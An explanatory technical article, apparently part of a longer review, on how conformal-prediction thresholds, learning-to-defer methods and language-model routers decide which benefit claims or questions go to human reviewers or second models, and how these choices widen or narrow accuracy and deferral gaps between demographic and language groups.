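People did worst on whichever type they saw most, unlike in tasks such as airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced conditions, participants who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

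The study compared types of image, not demographic groups, but the effect could differ between groups if a router defers their cases at different rates. Suppose that under a new threshold, 90% of deferred claims are ineligible, and caseworkers' accuracy on deferred claims falls by 10 percentage points for every group. Final accuracy would fall by 4 points for a group with 40% of its claims deferred, and by half a point for a group with 5% deferred. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, but they didn't test whether this helps.

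### Do final errors depend on the thresholds?

Tasar's results don't fully support the claim that calibration hardly affects final errors. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the gap in false positive rates is 2.5 points with either shared or separate thresholds. But the gap in false negative rates is 5.5 points with a shared threshold and 7.3 points with separate ones, a difference of almost 2 points, although Tasar reports that differences are within 1 point. The results vary so much across datasets and runs that this increase may not be reliable.

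The formula for final accuracy shows when the claim would hold. Suppose a higher threshold moves a share m of a group's cases from the model to reviewers. The model would have been right on a share q of these cases, and reviewers are right on a share h. With two labels and no empty sets:

change in the group's final accuracy = m × (h − q)

Final accuracy stays the same only if reviewers are exactly as accurate as the model on the cases that move between them. The same formula covers false negatives when applied only to eligible people, and false positives when applied only to ineligible people. The gap between groups can also stay the same if both gain or lose equally, but separate thresholds usually move the groups in opposite directions.

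The Adult dataset is a good test, because separate thresholds changed both gaps substantially: coverage from 5.0 to 1.2 points and deferral from 5.1 to 12.9. If the group with lower coverage also has more deferrals, the gap in final accuracy is:

coverage gap + (1 − h) × deferral gap

If reviewers are right 90% of the time, replacing the shared threshold with separate ones reduces the gap in final accuracy between the groups from 5.5 to 2.5 points, even though reviewers treat both groups alike. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, the gap falls only from 6.5 to 5.1 points.

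Averages over six datasets can hide such effects. In the results on final errors, the deferral gap grew by only 4 points on average. If the model was right on 60–70% of the cases that moved between the model and reviewers, reviewers with 90% accuracy would change final accuracy by only about 1 point.

### Unequal reviewers and limited capacity

Tasar finds that unequal reviewer accuracy can widen the accuracy gap between groups in a case where the group with less accurate reviews also has more deferrals.

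Separate thresholds can also narrow the accuracy gap. In the earlier example, reviewers were right on 85% of the first group's cases and 95% of the second's, so deferring 25% of each group created a gap of 2.5 points. If separate thresholds defer 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, reviewer mistakes lower accuracy by 1.5 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, and the gap shrinks to half a point. An office therefore can't tell whether separate thresholds will widen its accuracy gap until it has measured reviewer accuracy for each group.

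Widening is probably more common, because the groups with more deferrals often have cases that are hard for people too.

In Tasar's simulation, limited review capacity widened the accuracy gap by similar proportions under both kinds of threshold. In other circumstances, it can change which kind of threshold gives the smaller gap.

At the benefits office with 2,000 claims, for example, caseworkers are right on 80% of the claims they review. Suppose they can review only 200 claims, the office rejects the other deferred claims, and half of those rejections are correct.

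| | Final accuracy, under 40 | Final accuracy, 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold, unlimited review | 90.5% | 81.3% | 9.2 points |
| Separate thresholds, unlimited review | 89.0% | 82.0% | 7.0 points |
| Shared threshold, 200 reviews | 88.2% | 77.3% | 10.9 points |
| Separate thresholds, 200 reviews | 88.2% | 75.3% | 12.8 points |

Separate thresholds narrow the accuracy gap when review is unlimited, but widen it when only 200 reviews are available, because they defer 40% of the older group's claims and most of those are then rejected automatically. An office that expects a backlog should compare thresholds using the number of reviews it can complete.

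In Tasar's main simulation, unreviewed cases get the model's best guess instead of an automatic rejection. Automatic rejection is worse for a group with many eligible people among its deferred cases, and all its mistakes deny benefits to eligible claimants.

### A fair model and a fair reviewer can make an unfair pair

A router can treat two age groups unequally even when the model and the caseworkers each treat them equally, so an office that checks only the model and the caseworkers separately can miss the problem. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) includes a four-case example of this, which the table adapts to the benefits office. All four claimants are eligible, so every rejection is a mistake.

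| Claimant | Age group | Model alone | Caseworker alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 40 | approves | rejects | model decides: approved |
| B | Under 40 | rejects | approves | caseworker decides: approved |
| C | 40 and over | approves | approves | approved |
| D | 40 and over | rejects | rejects | rejected |

The model and the caseworker each approve half of the eligible claimants in each age group, so each satisfies *equality of opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates. But the best combination of the two approves both eligible younger claimants and only one of the two older ones. The model and the caseworker reject different younger claimants, so each younger claimant's case can go to whichever of them would approve it. They both reject the same older claimant, who is therefore turned down no matter which of them decides.

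Any deferral rule that gets more than half of these cases right must be unfair by this measure, because it can't get more than 50% right for older claimants and all the improvement has to come from younger ones. But no older claimant is worse off than before, and restoring equality without a better model or caseworker would mean rejecting an eligible younger claimant. It would be better to find a reviewer who can recognize cases like D.

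An office should therefore check how often reviewers correct the model's mistakes in each group, as well as how accurate they are overall.

Charusaie and Samadi propose choosing the classifier and the deferral rule together, with limits on unfairness in the final decisions. They prove that finding the best fixed rule can be NP-hard, which means a fast general method is unlikely to exist, so their solution allows some random choices. The drawback is that two identical claims might go to different deciders. In tests on COMPAS and ACS Income, their method kept to the fairness limits better than the methods they compared it with.

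### Deferring to a biased reviewer

A singleton rule ignores how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an alternative called *learning to defer*, which trains a model to take the reviewer's strengths and biases into account. For each case, the training minimizes:

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss

Here s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 otherwise, and a loss is a penalty for a bad prediction. Earlier methods applied a fixed penalty to every deferral. Madras and colleagues prove that this approach is equivalent to the earlier one if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of human reviewers.

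The experiments used COMPAS and a set of health insurance records, with neural networks simulating reviewers who had information the model lacked. When the reviewer was strongly biased, the system deferred cases from the two groups at different rates to counteract the bias. Another test made the reviewer unreliable for one group by reversing 30% of its decisions on younger defendants or male patients. The system then deferred fewer cases from that group and more from the other. The best systems were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone.

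In these tests, unequal deferral was the remedy, because equal deferral rates would have sent more people to a reviewer who was biased against them or unreliable for them. The size of the benefit is less informative, because the COMPAS reviewer's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which no real judge knows.

Later work extends the method. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* covers teams whose members differ in expertise and biases, and the system learns which of them to consult. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train a separate model for each patient group. Another network sets how much weight to give each model and the clinician. This network uses patients' groups in training but not when it assigns new cases. They report better trade-offs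 between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than with methods that address fairness and cooperation separately.

Zhang and colleagues criticize the original method for requiring each person's group at the time of the decision. The version that sets separate cutoffs for each group does require it. The other version seems to need group membership only in training, and the inputs listed for COMPAS don't include race.

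All of these methods need data on how reviewers decide, and training usually also needs true labels. In many offices, the reviewers supply those labels. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, show how this can preserve bias. In their example, every reviewer is always right about one group and right half the time about the other. If 80% of reviewers are biased against group A and 20% against group B, and the system picks reviewers at random, accuracy starts at 60% for group A and 90% for group B. They prove that retraining on the resulting decisions does not shrink this gap. They propose using what the office already knows about its reviewers, such as their background, to match them with suitable cases from the start.

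The same problem can affect a prediction-set router, even though its threshold doesn't depend on the reviewer. If caseworkers' past decisions serve as the true labels in the calibration set, 90% coverage means 90% of the sets contain the decision a caseworker would have made. If caseworkers used to reject eligible older claimants, those rejections would count as correct in the coverage figures.

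## When a second model takes the deferred cases

A router can send deferred cases to a second language model instead of a person. The model answers within seconds, costs very little and never builds a backlog. It can also answer the same case several times, so an office can measure how consistent it is. The main risk is that both models make mistakes on the same cases, so that a group that is hard for one is hard for both.

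### Shared mistakes

Suppose a second model is right on 90% of all claims in both age groups. The first model defers 200 of every 1,000 claims in each group, and its best guess would be wrong on 80 of those.

| Among 200 deferred claims | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 8 | 60 |
| Only the first model wrong | 72 | 20 |
| Only the second model wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Second model's accuracy | 90% | 65% |
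| Extra right decisions from deferral | 60 | 10 |

For younger claimants, the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so the second model is wrong on 10% of the deferred claims, the same rate as on all claims. For older claimants, 70 of the second model's 100 mistakes fall among the deferred claims. Deferral therefore raises final accuracy by 6 points for younger claimants and by 1 point for older ones. An office that tested the second model on a random sample of claims would find it equally accurate for both groups and miss its higher error rate on older claimants' deferred claims.

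*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between two models' errors as *joint failure*, the share of cases that both models get wrong among those that at least one gets wrong. Here it is 9% for younger claimants (8 of 92) and 67% for older ones (60 of 90). The paper also measures *error agreement*, how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer. With only two labels they always do, so an office that treats agreement between its models as confirmation can't catch a joint failure.

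Two real models are sometimes both less accurate for the same group. In the photo task from the randomized trials, the classifier's prediction sets were largest, and missed the true occupation most often, for older people. When Liu and colleagues gave the photos to a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, without any sets, it was right on 65% of the photos of older people and 83% of those of younger people. In the voice task, the classifier's sets missed the true emotion more often for men than for women, but the second model was right about 21% of the time for both, not far above guessing.

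Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a second model from another company therefore only partly avoids shared errors.

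They also simulated employers who each use a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, that share would have been 0.3%. Some of the agreement between rankings may be justified, because all the employers had the same job description and some applicants were a poor fit for it.

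People's mistakes may overlap less than models' mistakes do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. It also doesn't measure how far a person's errors overlap with a model's, the overlap that matters when a person reviews a model's cases.

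Adding more models and taking a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. Weaker models in the vote probably also lowered its accuracy.

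It makes more sense to choose a second model for what it adds to the first. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) ranks models by how many labelled questions each one answers correctly among those that every higher-ranked model missed. A weak model can then rank above a stronger one if it answers questions that the others miss. The system needed a median of 24% fewer model calls than one that scores each model in isolation, for the same guaranteed limit on the risk that every model called is wrong. The guarantee covers only whether at least one model is right, so the system still needs a way to pick the right answer. An office could count each model's added right answers separately for each demographic group.

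### Replacing trial participants with a language model

Liu and colleagues used language models to repeat the photo, biography and voice tasks from the trials with people. They added a fourth task, in which the model picks one of ten income brackets from a person's census data and the groups are defined by race. As in the trials, the prediction sets were an aid, and the language model decided every case. Their evaluator works as follows:

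1. A separate classifier produces a prediction set for each test case.
2. The language model receives the case, the full list of labels and the prediction set, which most of the prompts describe as a shorter list of options that are more likely to be correct. In the control condition, the prompt leaves out the set.
3. The model answers each question four to eight times, and the evaluator records the share of right answers.
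4. The same kind of regression as in the human trials gives maxROR for each calibration method. It has one added term, *adoption*, which is the share of answers that came from the prediction set.

The method is cheap. GPT-4o-mini's 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, and 10,800 answers about voices from a GPT-4o model that accepts audio cost $16. The researchers ran the other two tasks on a single graphics card, using Qwen2.5-VL for photos and Qwen2.5-7B for incomes. Participants in the human trials received about £1,500 for 30,000 to 42,500 answers.

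The prompts have two weaknesses. According to the paper, the model receives the coverage guarantee, but only the printed prompt for voices states a confidence level. In the income task, the printed control prompt leaves out the person's race, while the prompt with a prediction set includes it. If the experiment used these prompts, the income results mix the effect of the prediction sets with the effect of knowing the person's race.

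### How well the evaluator matches people

The table compares maxROR for people and for language models, where 1 means that every group benefits equally.

| Task | People, shared threshold | People, separate thresholds | Model, shared threshold | Model, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (FACET) | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies (Bias in Bios) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
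| Voices (RAVDESS) | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

Separate thresholds led to more unequal benefits in all three tasks, for both people and models. The models showed less inequality than people on photos and biographies, but much more on voices.

The agreement on biographies is weak evidence. The two values, 1.07 and 1.08, differ by only 0.01. When Liu and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, the averages were 1.09 and 1.10, and their reported standard errors imply that individual resamples varied by about 0.07. The order also depends on whether the regression includes the adoption term. Without it, maxROR is 1.27 for the shared threshold and 1.10 for separate ones, the reverse of the human result. The researchers give this mismatch as a reason to include adoption, so the biographies aren't an independent check on the regression.

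The evidence from photos and voices is better because accuracy changed in the same direction as in the human trials. Separate thresholds lowered the model's accuracy on photos of older people from 70% to 65% and raised it on photos of younger people from 86% to 87%. For voices, accuracy rose from 45% to 51% for women and fell from 44% to 39% for men.

The size of the inequality depends heavily on which model makes the decisions. When a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, did the biography task, maxROR was 1.50 with the shared threshold and 1.66 with separate ones. Its accuracy was 68% without the prediction sets and rose by about 8 percentage points with them, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 79% without them and rose by 2. If the sets help a decision-maker more, there is probably more room for that help to differ between groups.

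The evaluator is therefore a reasonable way to choose which calibration methods to test on people, which is how the researchers propose to use it. It can't predict how unequal the benefits would be for a particular office's caseworkers.

If the office's second decider is a language model, the evaluator can test that decider directly instead of standing in for a human reviewer. The office would need to use the same model and prompt as in its router and count only the cases that the router would defer. With the shared threshold, about 61% of the biographies had a prediction set with only one label, so a router would not have sent them to the second model.

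The office should also check that the second model is more accurate than the first. On voices, the language model was right 44% of the time with the shared-threshold sets, while the classifier that produced the sets was right 70% of the time. On incomes, the figures were 20% and 31%. These figures cover all cases, and the comparison could differ on the deferred ones, but a second model might well have made decisions less accurate in both tasks.

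### Small-to-large routing in four languages

To save money, many companies have a small model answer first and use a router to send uncertain questions to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It used three model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) and three tasks (reading comprehension, academic knowledge and reasoning, and topic classification), which makes nine settings. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones 3 to 4 billion.

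The router measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the small model's top two options. It pooled the questions from all four languages and escalated the half with the lowest confidence. Escalation rates differed between languages by 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points, depending on the setting. The largest gap was for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the router escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones. English had the lowest escalation rate in five of the nine settings, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

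The researchers then tried *equal quotas*, which escalate the least confident half of cases in each language. In seven settings, overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of pooled routing. In the other two, both with Qwen3, equal quotas lowered accuracy by 0.69 points on reading comprehension and raised it by 0.38 points on knowledge and reasoning. The table gives averages over all nine settings.

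| Language | Escalation rate, pooled | Final accuracy, pooled | Final accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Pooled routing escalated a larger share of cases in the languages where the models did worse. This was mostly an advantage for those languages, because the larger model was more accurate in every language and setting, and escalating to it doesn't mean waiting weeks for a caseworker. Hossen and colleagues conclude that pooled routing most clearly disadvantages English, but English also had the highest accuracy, and equal quotas widened its lead over Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points. An office that wanted more equal accuracy would therefore have had reason to keep the unequal escalation rates.

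Escalation corrects a mistake only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. On topic classification, such a case had lower confidence than one chosen at random from the rest about 71% of the time. The figure was 61% for reading comprehension and 51% for knowledge and reasoning, where the router did little better than escalating questions at random.

The two models also shared many mistakes. The last column below shows the share of questions in each language that both would get wrong if their mistakes were unrelated, which is the product of their error rates in that language.

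| Task | Both models wrong | Both wrong if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 21–28% | 14–24% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 64–67% | 56–65% |
| Topic classification | 11–12% | 4–7% |

On topic classification, the larger models were wrong on 14–17% of questions, so most of their mistakes were on questions the small model also missed. The models in each pair come from the same family, which may explain part of the overlap. Some questions are also harder than others for any model.

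The study's results are relevant to routers that use prediction sets, although the study didn't use them. With two labels, ranking cases by the difference between the top two probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by the top probability, so pooled routing selects cases the same way a shared conformal threshold does. Equal quotas correspond to separate thresholds that equalize deferral rates instead of coverage. With more labels, the study's routers and prediction-set routers select somewhat different cases, but both can defer one group more often because the model is less confident about it. The sizes of the gaps may not carry over, and the study's routers have no coverage guarantee.

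### When the wording of a question changes its route

Some routers choose a model before any model has answered, based on a rough estimate of the question's complexity. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested whether such routers treat varieties of English equally. The test covered several measures of complexity, including length, and each router sent simpler text to weaker models.

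Koul compared 37,704 sentences by people learning English with corrected versions of the same sentences. A router based on length sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 pairs, and to a stronger one in 474. Both versions went to the same model in the other 95% of pairs. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter, so the router classifies them as simpler.

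A second test used 279 questions that software had rewritten in African American English and Indian English. The length router moved the African American English version to a weaker model 68 times and to a stronger one 42 times, and it moved the Indian English version to a weaker model 101 times and to a stronger one 34 times. Other measures of complexity didn't show the same pattern. One readability formula sent learners' sentences to stronger models more often than to weaker ones.

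Being sent to a weaker model had no significant effect on accuracy in this test. The differences within each model were more important:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Moving questions from the 8B model to Claude Opus raises accuracy by 28 points in standard English, 23 in Indian English and 20 in African American English. A router that deferred questions from all three groups equally often could therefore help speakers of standard English most. These figures cover all the questions, including those a router would not defer, and the rewritten questions may differ from how people write.

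The length effect may not occur in a conformal router, which uses the first model's scores instead of text length. But those scores can also change with wording. An office can check this with the same kind of paired test, by giving its router two versions of the same claim and comparing the prediction sets.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Some systems ask the model whether to act or escalate instead of using a fixed threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight models make this decision. The main tasks were predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

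The best choice depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. A model should escalate if its chance of being right is below:

1 − cost of a review / cost of a wrong decision

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, the cutoff is 75%.

The researchers tested what cutoff each model used in practice by telling it how accurate a simple rule was for that type of case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. They then estimated the stated accuracy at which the model would escalate half of the time. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was above 100%, so the model tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Larger models didn't consistently have higher or lower cutoffs than smaller ones.

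Without this information, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But for particular case types, which were based on features such as credit scores, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. If such features differ between demographic groups, the model could escalate too many of one group's cases and too few of another's.

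Instructions helped some models. When mistakes cost four times as much as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62% of the time. Telling it the costs or letting it reason at length made almost no difference alone, but doing both raised the rate to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised the rate from 65% to 87%.

After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice close to 100% of the time, but only when the prompt stated its accuracy. The model had learned to do the calculation but not to judge its own reliability. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually 75–85%, and made the better choice only 48–68% of the time at this cost ratio.

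A separate model can make that judgement instead. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple model to predict when a language model's content moderation decision is wrong. The simple model uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. On English texts, it sent 16% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions to human review, compared with 37% for the best simple confidence cutoff. The reported costs imply that both methods caught about 100 of 150 mistakes. The dollar savings look too large because the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice.

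On videos in 12 languages, the method cut the share of GPT-4o-mini's decisions that were reviewed from 36% to 27%, but it didn't reduce review for the Qwen3 and Llama models. The main results combine all the languages, so they don't show whether the system escalated videos in some languages more often than others. A single cutoff on the predicted chance of error can produce unequal deferral rates, as a shared conformal threshold can.

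Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made the language models more confident without making their confidence more reliable. Reasoning did help in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, but those prompts supplied an accuracy figure, so the model only had to reason about how to use it, whereas in content moderation it had to estimate its own accuracy.

### Would newer models change the results?

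None of these studies of routing, escalation or the evaluator names a current frontier model. The newest models they name are GPT-5-mini and the Qwen3.5 family. Koul doesn't say which version of Claude Opus the audit used. Liu and colleagues mostly used small models or models from 2024.

Current models would make fewer mistakes on most of these tasks, and routers built on them would probably need to defer fewer cases. The gaps between groups may not shrink at the same rate. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, and in Koul's audit the most accurate model lost the most accuracy on both non-standard varieties of English. An office that upgrades either model should remeasure, for each group, how many of the first model's mistakes the second corrects.

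## Which calibration choices narrow which gap

Calibration determines whose cases are deferred, whether a caseworker or a second model takes them. Besides pooled and group-wise calibration, an office can group labels instead of people, set thresholds that equalize deferral rates across groups, or compromise between these aims. Most of these choices either narrow one gap while widening another or send more cases to review, and some require knowing the person's group at decision time.

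### Label-clustered calibration

Some labels are harder to predict than others, and demographic groups often differ in which labels they have. *Label-clustered calibration* uses a separate threshold for each cluster of similar labels, shared by all demographic groups. Liu and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Set aside 30% of the calibration cases for forming the clusters.
2. For each label, take the scores of the cases that truly have it and calculate their 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles. A standard algorithm, k-means, puts labels with similar percentiles in the same cluster. Labels with nine or fewer cases are too rare to cluster and get the pooled threshold.
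3. Compute each cluster's threshold from the remaining 70%, using only cases whose true label is in that cluster.
4. For a new case, include each label whose score is at or below the threshold for that label's cluster.

With α = 0.1, coverage is at least 90% among cases whose true label belongs to a given cluster, but this guarantee doesn't extend to each demographic group. The procedure doesn't use demographic data, although an office needs it to choose the number of clusters by comparing gaps between groups.

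With two labels, clustering can only mean a separate threshold for each label. Suppose the benefits office's thresholds are 0.80 for "eligible" and 0.60 for "not eligible". Claims with a probability of eligibility from 0.20 to 0.60 then go to a caseworker, instead of those from 0.30 to 0.70. Whether this narrows the deferral gap depends on how many of each age group's claims fall in the new range.

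### Why clustering labels might equalize set sizes

Suppose prediction sets average 1.2 labels for teachers' biographies and 2.2 for surgeons', regardless of gender. If 70% of the women are teachers and 30% are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for the men, the averages are 1.5 labels for women and 1.9 for men. The 0.4-label gap comes entirely from the different mix of occupations.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives an upper limit on the gap between any two groups:

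set-size gap ≤ spread within clusters + spread between clusters + difference on the same labels

- **Spread within clusters** compares labels in the same cluster, for one of the two groups. It is the difference in average set size between the label with the largest sets and the label with the smallest, in whichever cluster this difference is greatest.
- **Spread between clusters** is the difference, for that same group, between the clusters with the largest and smallest average set sizes.
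- **Difference on the same labels** compares the two groups' average set sizes among people with the same true label, then averages over labels, using the other group's mix of labels.

In the example, pooled calibration puts both occupations in one cluster. The spread within that cluster is 1.0 label and the other two terms are zero, so the limit on the gap is 1.0, well above the actual gap of 0.4.

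Clusters of similarly difficult labels should have little spread within them. But if every label gets its own cluster and set sizes stay the same, the spread within clusters falls to zero and the spread between clusters rises to 1.0. Clustering helps only if the new thresholds make set sizes more equal across labels, and the theorem doesn't show that they will. A cluster of hard labels gets a higher threshold, which can enlarge sets that were already large.

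Group-wise calibration can apply different thresholds to two people with the same true label, which is the main argument against it. Label-clustered calibration avoids this, but so does pooled calibration. The theory therefore gives reason to expect a smaller set-size gap under label-clustered calibration than under group-wise calibration, but no reason to expect a smaller gap than under pooled calibration. If the model is less certain about one group's cases even when the true label is the same, part of the gap comes from the data and remains under any shared threshold.

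### Why two clusters did best

Liu and colleagues varied the number of clusters from one (pooled calibration) to one per label. The set-size gap between women and men, averaged over 10 random data splits, was smallest with two clusters for both biographies and voices.

The three terms were also calculated separately for the voice data. As expected, more clusters reduced the spread within clusters and increased the spread between them. But the largest term was generally the difference in set size between women and men expressing the same emotion, and two clusters did best mainly because they reduced this difference. The theorem doesn't explain why they reduced it.

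The gap may have grown again with more clusters because each threshold depended on fewer cases. For voices, about 590 calibration recordings remained after clustering, or roughly 74 for each of the eight emotions. This explanation is weaker for biographies, where about 700 remained for each occupation.

The differences were also small. On one split of the biographies, the set-size gap was 0.050 labels with one cluster, 0.024 with two and 0.057 with ten. Two clusters gave the smallest gap, but six gave the most equal benefit, with a maxROR of 1.005 compared with 1.04. Across all ten settings, the correlation between the set-size gap and maxROR was only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest using the set-size gap to narrow down the number of clusters and then measuring the benefit directly. On these figures, the direct measurement matters more than the narrowing.

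### Five methods on four tasks

Liu and colleagues also compare two other methods. One, *group-clustered calibration*, gives each cluster of similar demographic groups its own threshold. With only two groups and two clusters, it is the same as group-wise calibration but with less data.

*Backward calibration* first limits the size of the prediction sets and accepts the coverage that results. It divides each label's score by the average calibration score, then chooses, for each case, the loosest cutoff that keeps the set within a maximum size. Each case has its own error rate, and the guarantee applies only to the average of these rates. The office estimates this average from the calibration set. Liu and colleagues raised the maximum size until coverage reached 90%.

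A language model made the decisions, using the prediction sets as an aid. Each cell gives, in order, maxROR, the average set size, and the percentage-point gain in accuracy over using no sets.

| Calibration | Photos | Biographies | Voices | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.09 / 2.62 / +2.9 | 1.07 / 1.68 / +1.8 | 1.11 / 1.89 / +23.2 | 1.19 / 5.35 / +5.7 |
| Group-wise | 1.38 / 2.69 / +3.0 | 1.08 / 1.80 / +2.0 | 1.79 / 1.86 / +23.5 | 1.18 / 7.16 / +0.2 |
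| Label-clustered | 1.14 / 2.92 / +4.8 | 1.02 / 1.81 / +0.8 | 1.12 / 1.92 / +25.1 | 1.07 / 5.33 / +4.0 |
| Group-clustered | 1.15 / 2.50 / +3.2 | 1.13 / 1.75 / +2.1 | 2.10 / 1.90 / +21.8 | 1.23 / 5.37 / +4.3 |
| Backward | 1.09 / 3.50 / +1.5 | 1.00 / 2.50 / +0.5 | 1.17 / 2.48 / +18.1 | 1.20 / 6.50 / +0.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that label-clustered calibration offers the best balance. Its average maxROR is 1.09, compared with 1.11 for pooled and backward calibration, and it gave the largest accuracy gains on photos and voices. But its lead over pooled calibration comes from the income task, where the printed control prompt leaves out the person's race. Over the other three tasks, both average 1.09. When the researchers resampled the data, the averages over all four tasks were 1.20 for label-clustered and backward calibration and 1.22 for pooled calibration. The results are good evidence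 against calibrating by group on photos and voices, but they don't clearly rank the three methods that ignore group membership.

Backward calibration did best on biographies and was marginally ahead of pooled calibration on photos. It also improved the decider's accuracy least on every task except incomes, where group-wise calibration improved it slightly less. Sets that help nobody have a maxROR of 1, so an office should look at maxROR and the accuracy gain together. When a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, decided on the biographies, label-clustered and backward calibration both had a maxROR of 1.36, but label-clustered calibration raised accuracy by 7.3 points and backward calibration by 3.7.

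#### How much the correlation rests on

Liu and colleagues report that on all four tasks, a smaller set-size gap goes along with a more equal benefit. Their evidence is 20 data points, one for each of five methods on each task, and they fitted a separate line for each task. The correlations calculated from their tables are 0.93 for photos, 0.80 for biographies, 0.97 for voices and 0.03 for incomes. With five points, a correlation below about 0.88 isn't significant at the 5% level.

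Most of the pattern comes from group-wise and group-clustered calibration, which had large set-size gaps and, on photos and voices, some of the most unequal benefits. Among the other three methods, the relationship holds for biographies but not for photos, and it is reversed for voices. The data support avoiding very unequal set sizes, but they don't show that reducing a small gap further makes the benefit more equal.

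#### What the methods would do in a router

The share of singletons shows how many cases a router would automate, which the comparison of benefits leaves out.

| Calibration | Biographies automated, women / men | Photos automated, younger / older people |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62% / 60% | 50% / 19% |
| Group-wise | 65% / 29% | 67% / 0% |
| Label-clustered | 45% / 43% | 10% / 5% |
| Group-clustered | 70% / 41% | 63% / 15% |
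| Backward | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On photos, label-clustered calibration narrowed the deferral gap between younger and older people from 32 points to 4, but it did so by cutting the automated share of all photos from 33% to 10%. The clusters may not have caused this change, because the researchers tuned the score separately for each method. The penalty for labels ranked below fourth was 1.38 with label clusters and 0.07 with pooled calibration. The larger penalty practically rules out sets of more than four labels, which by itself would make set sizes more equal.

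Backward calibration is unsuitable for the singleton rule. In a yes/no task, capping prediction sets at one label automates every claim, and capping them at two defers every claim. The deferral gap is zero in both cases, but only because the router sends every claim the same way.

### Thresholds that equalize deferral

An office can equalize deferral rates directly by giving each group the threshold that defers the chosen share of its cases. With two labels and no empty sets, this doesn't require true labels. To defer 20% of each group, the office sets each group's threshold at the 20th percentile of the best guess's probability across that group's recent claims. With more labels, it can raise or lower each group's threshold until the average set size, or the share of singletons, reaches the target.

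The office still needs labelled cases to control coverage. It can replace each label's score with the deferral rate at which that label would enter the set, using percentiles from separate data. Pooled calibration on these new scores then gives every group the same deferral rate and guarantees at least 90% coverage overall, but not within each group.

In the benefits office, with the mix of claims used to compare shared and separate thresholds, that rate is about 21.5%, and the coverage gap is again about 10 points. Like the equal quotas for each language, this policy requires knowing each person's group at decision time. It suits cases where being deferred is the main harm.

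### One higher threshold for everybody

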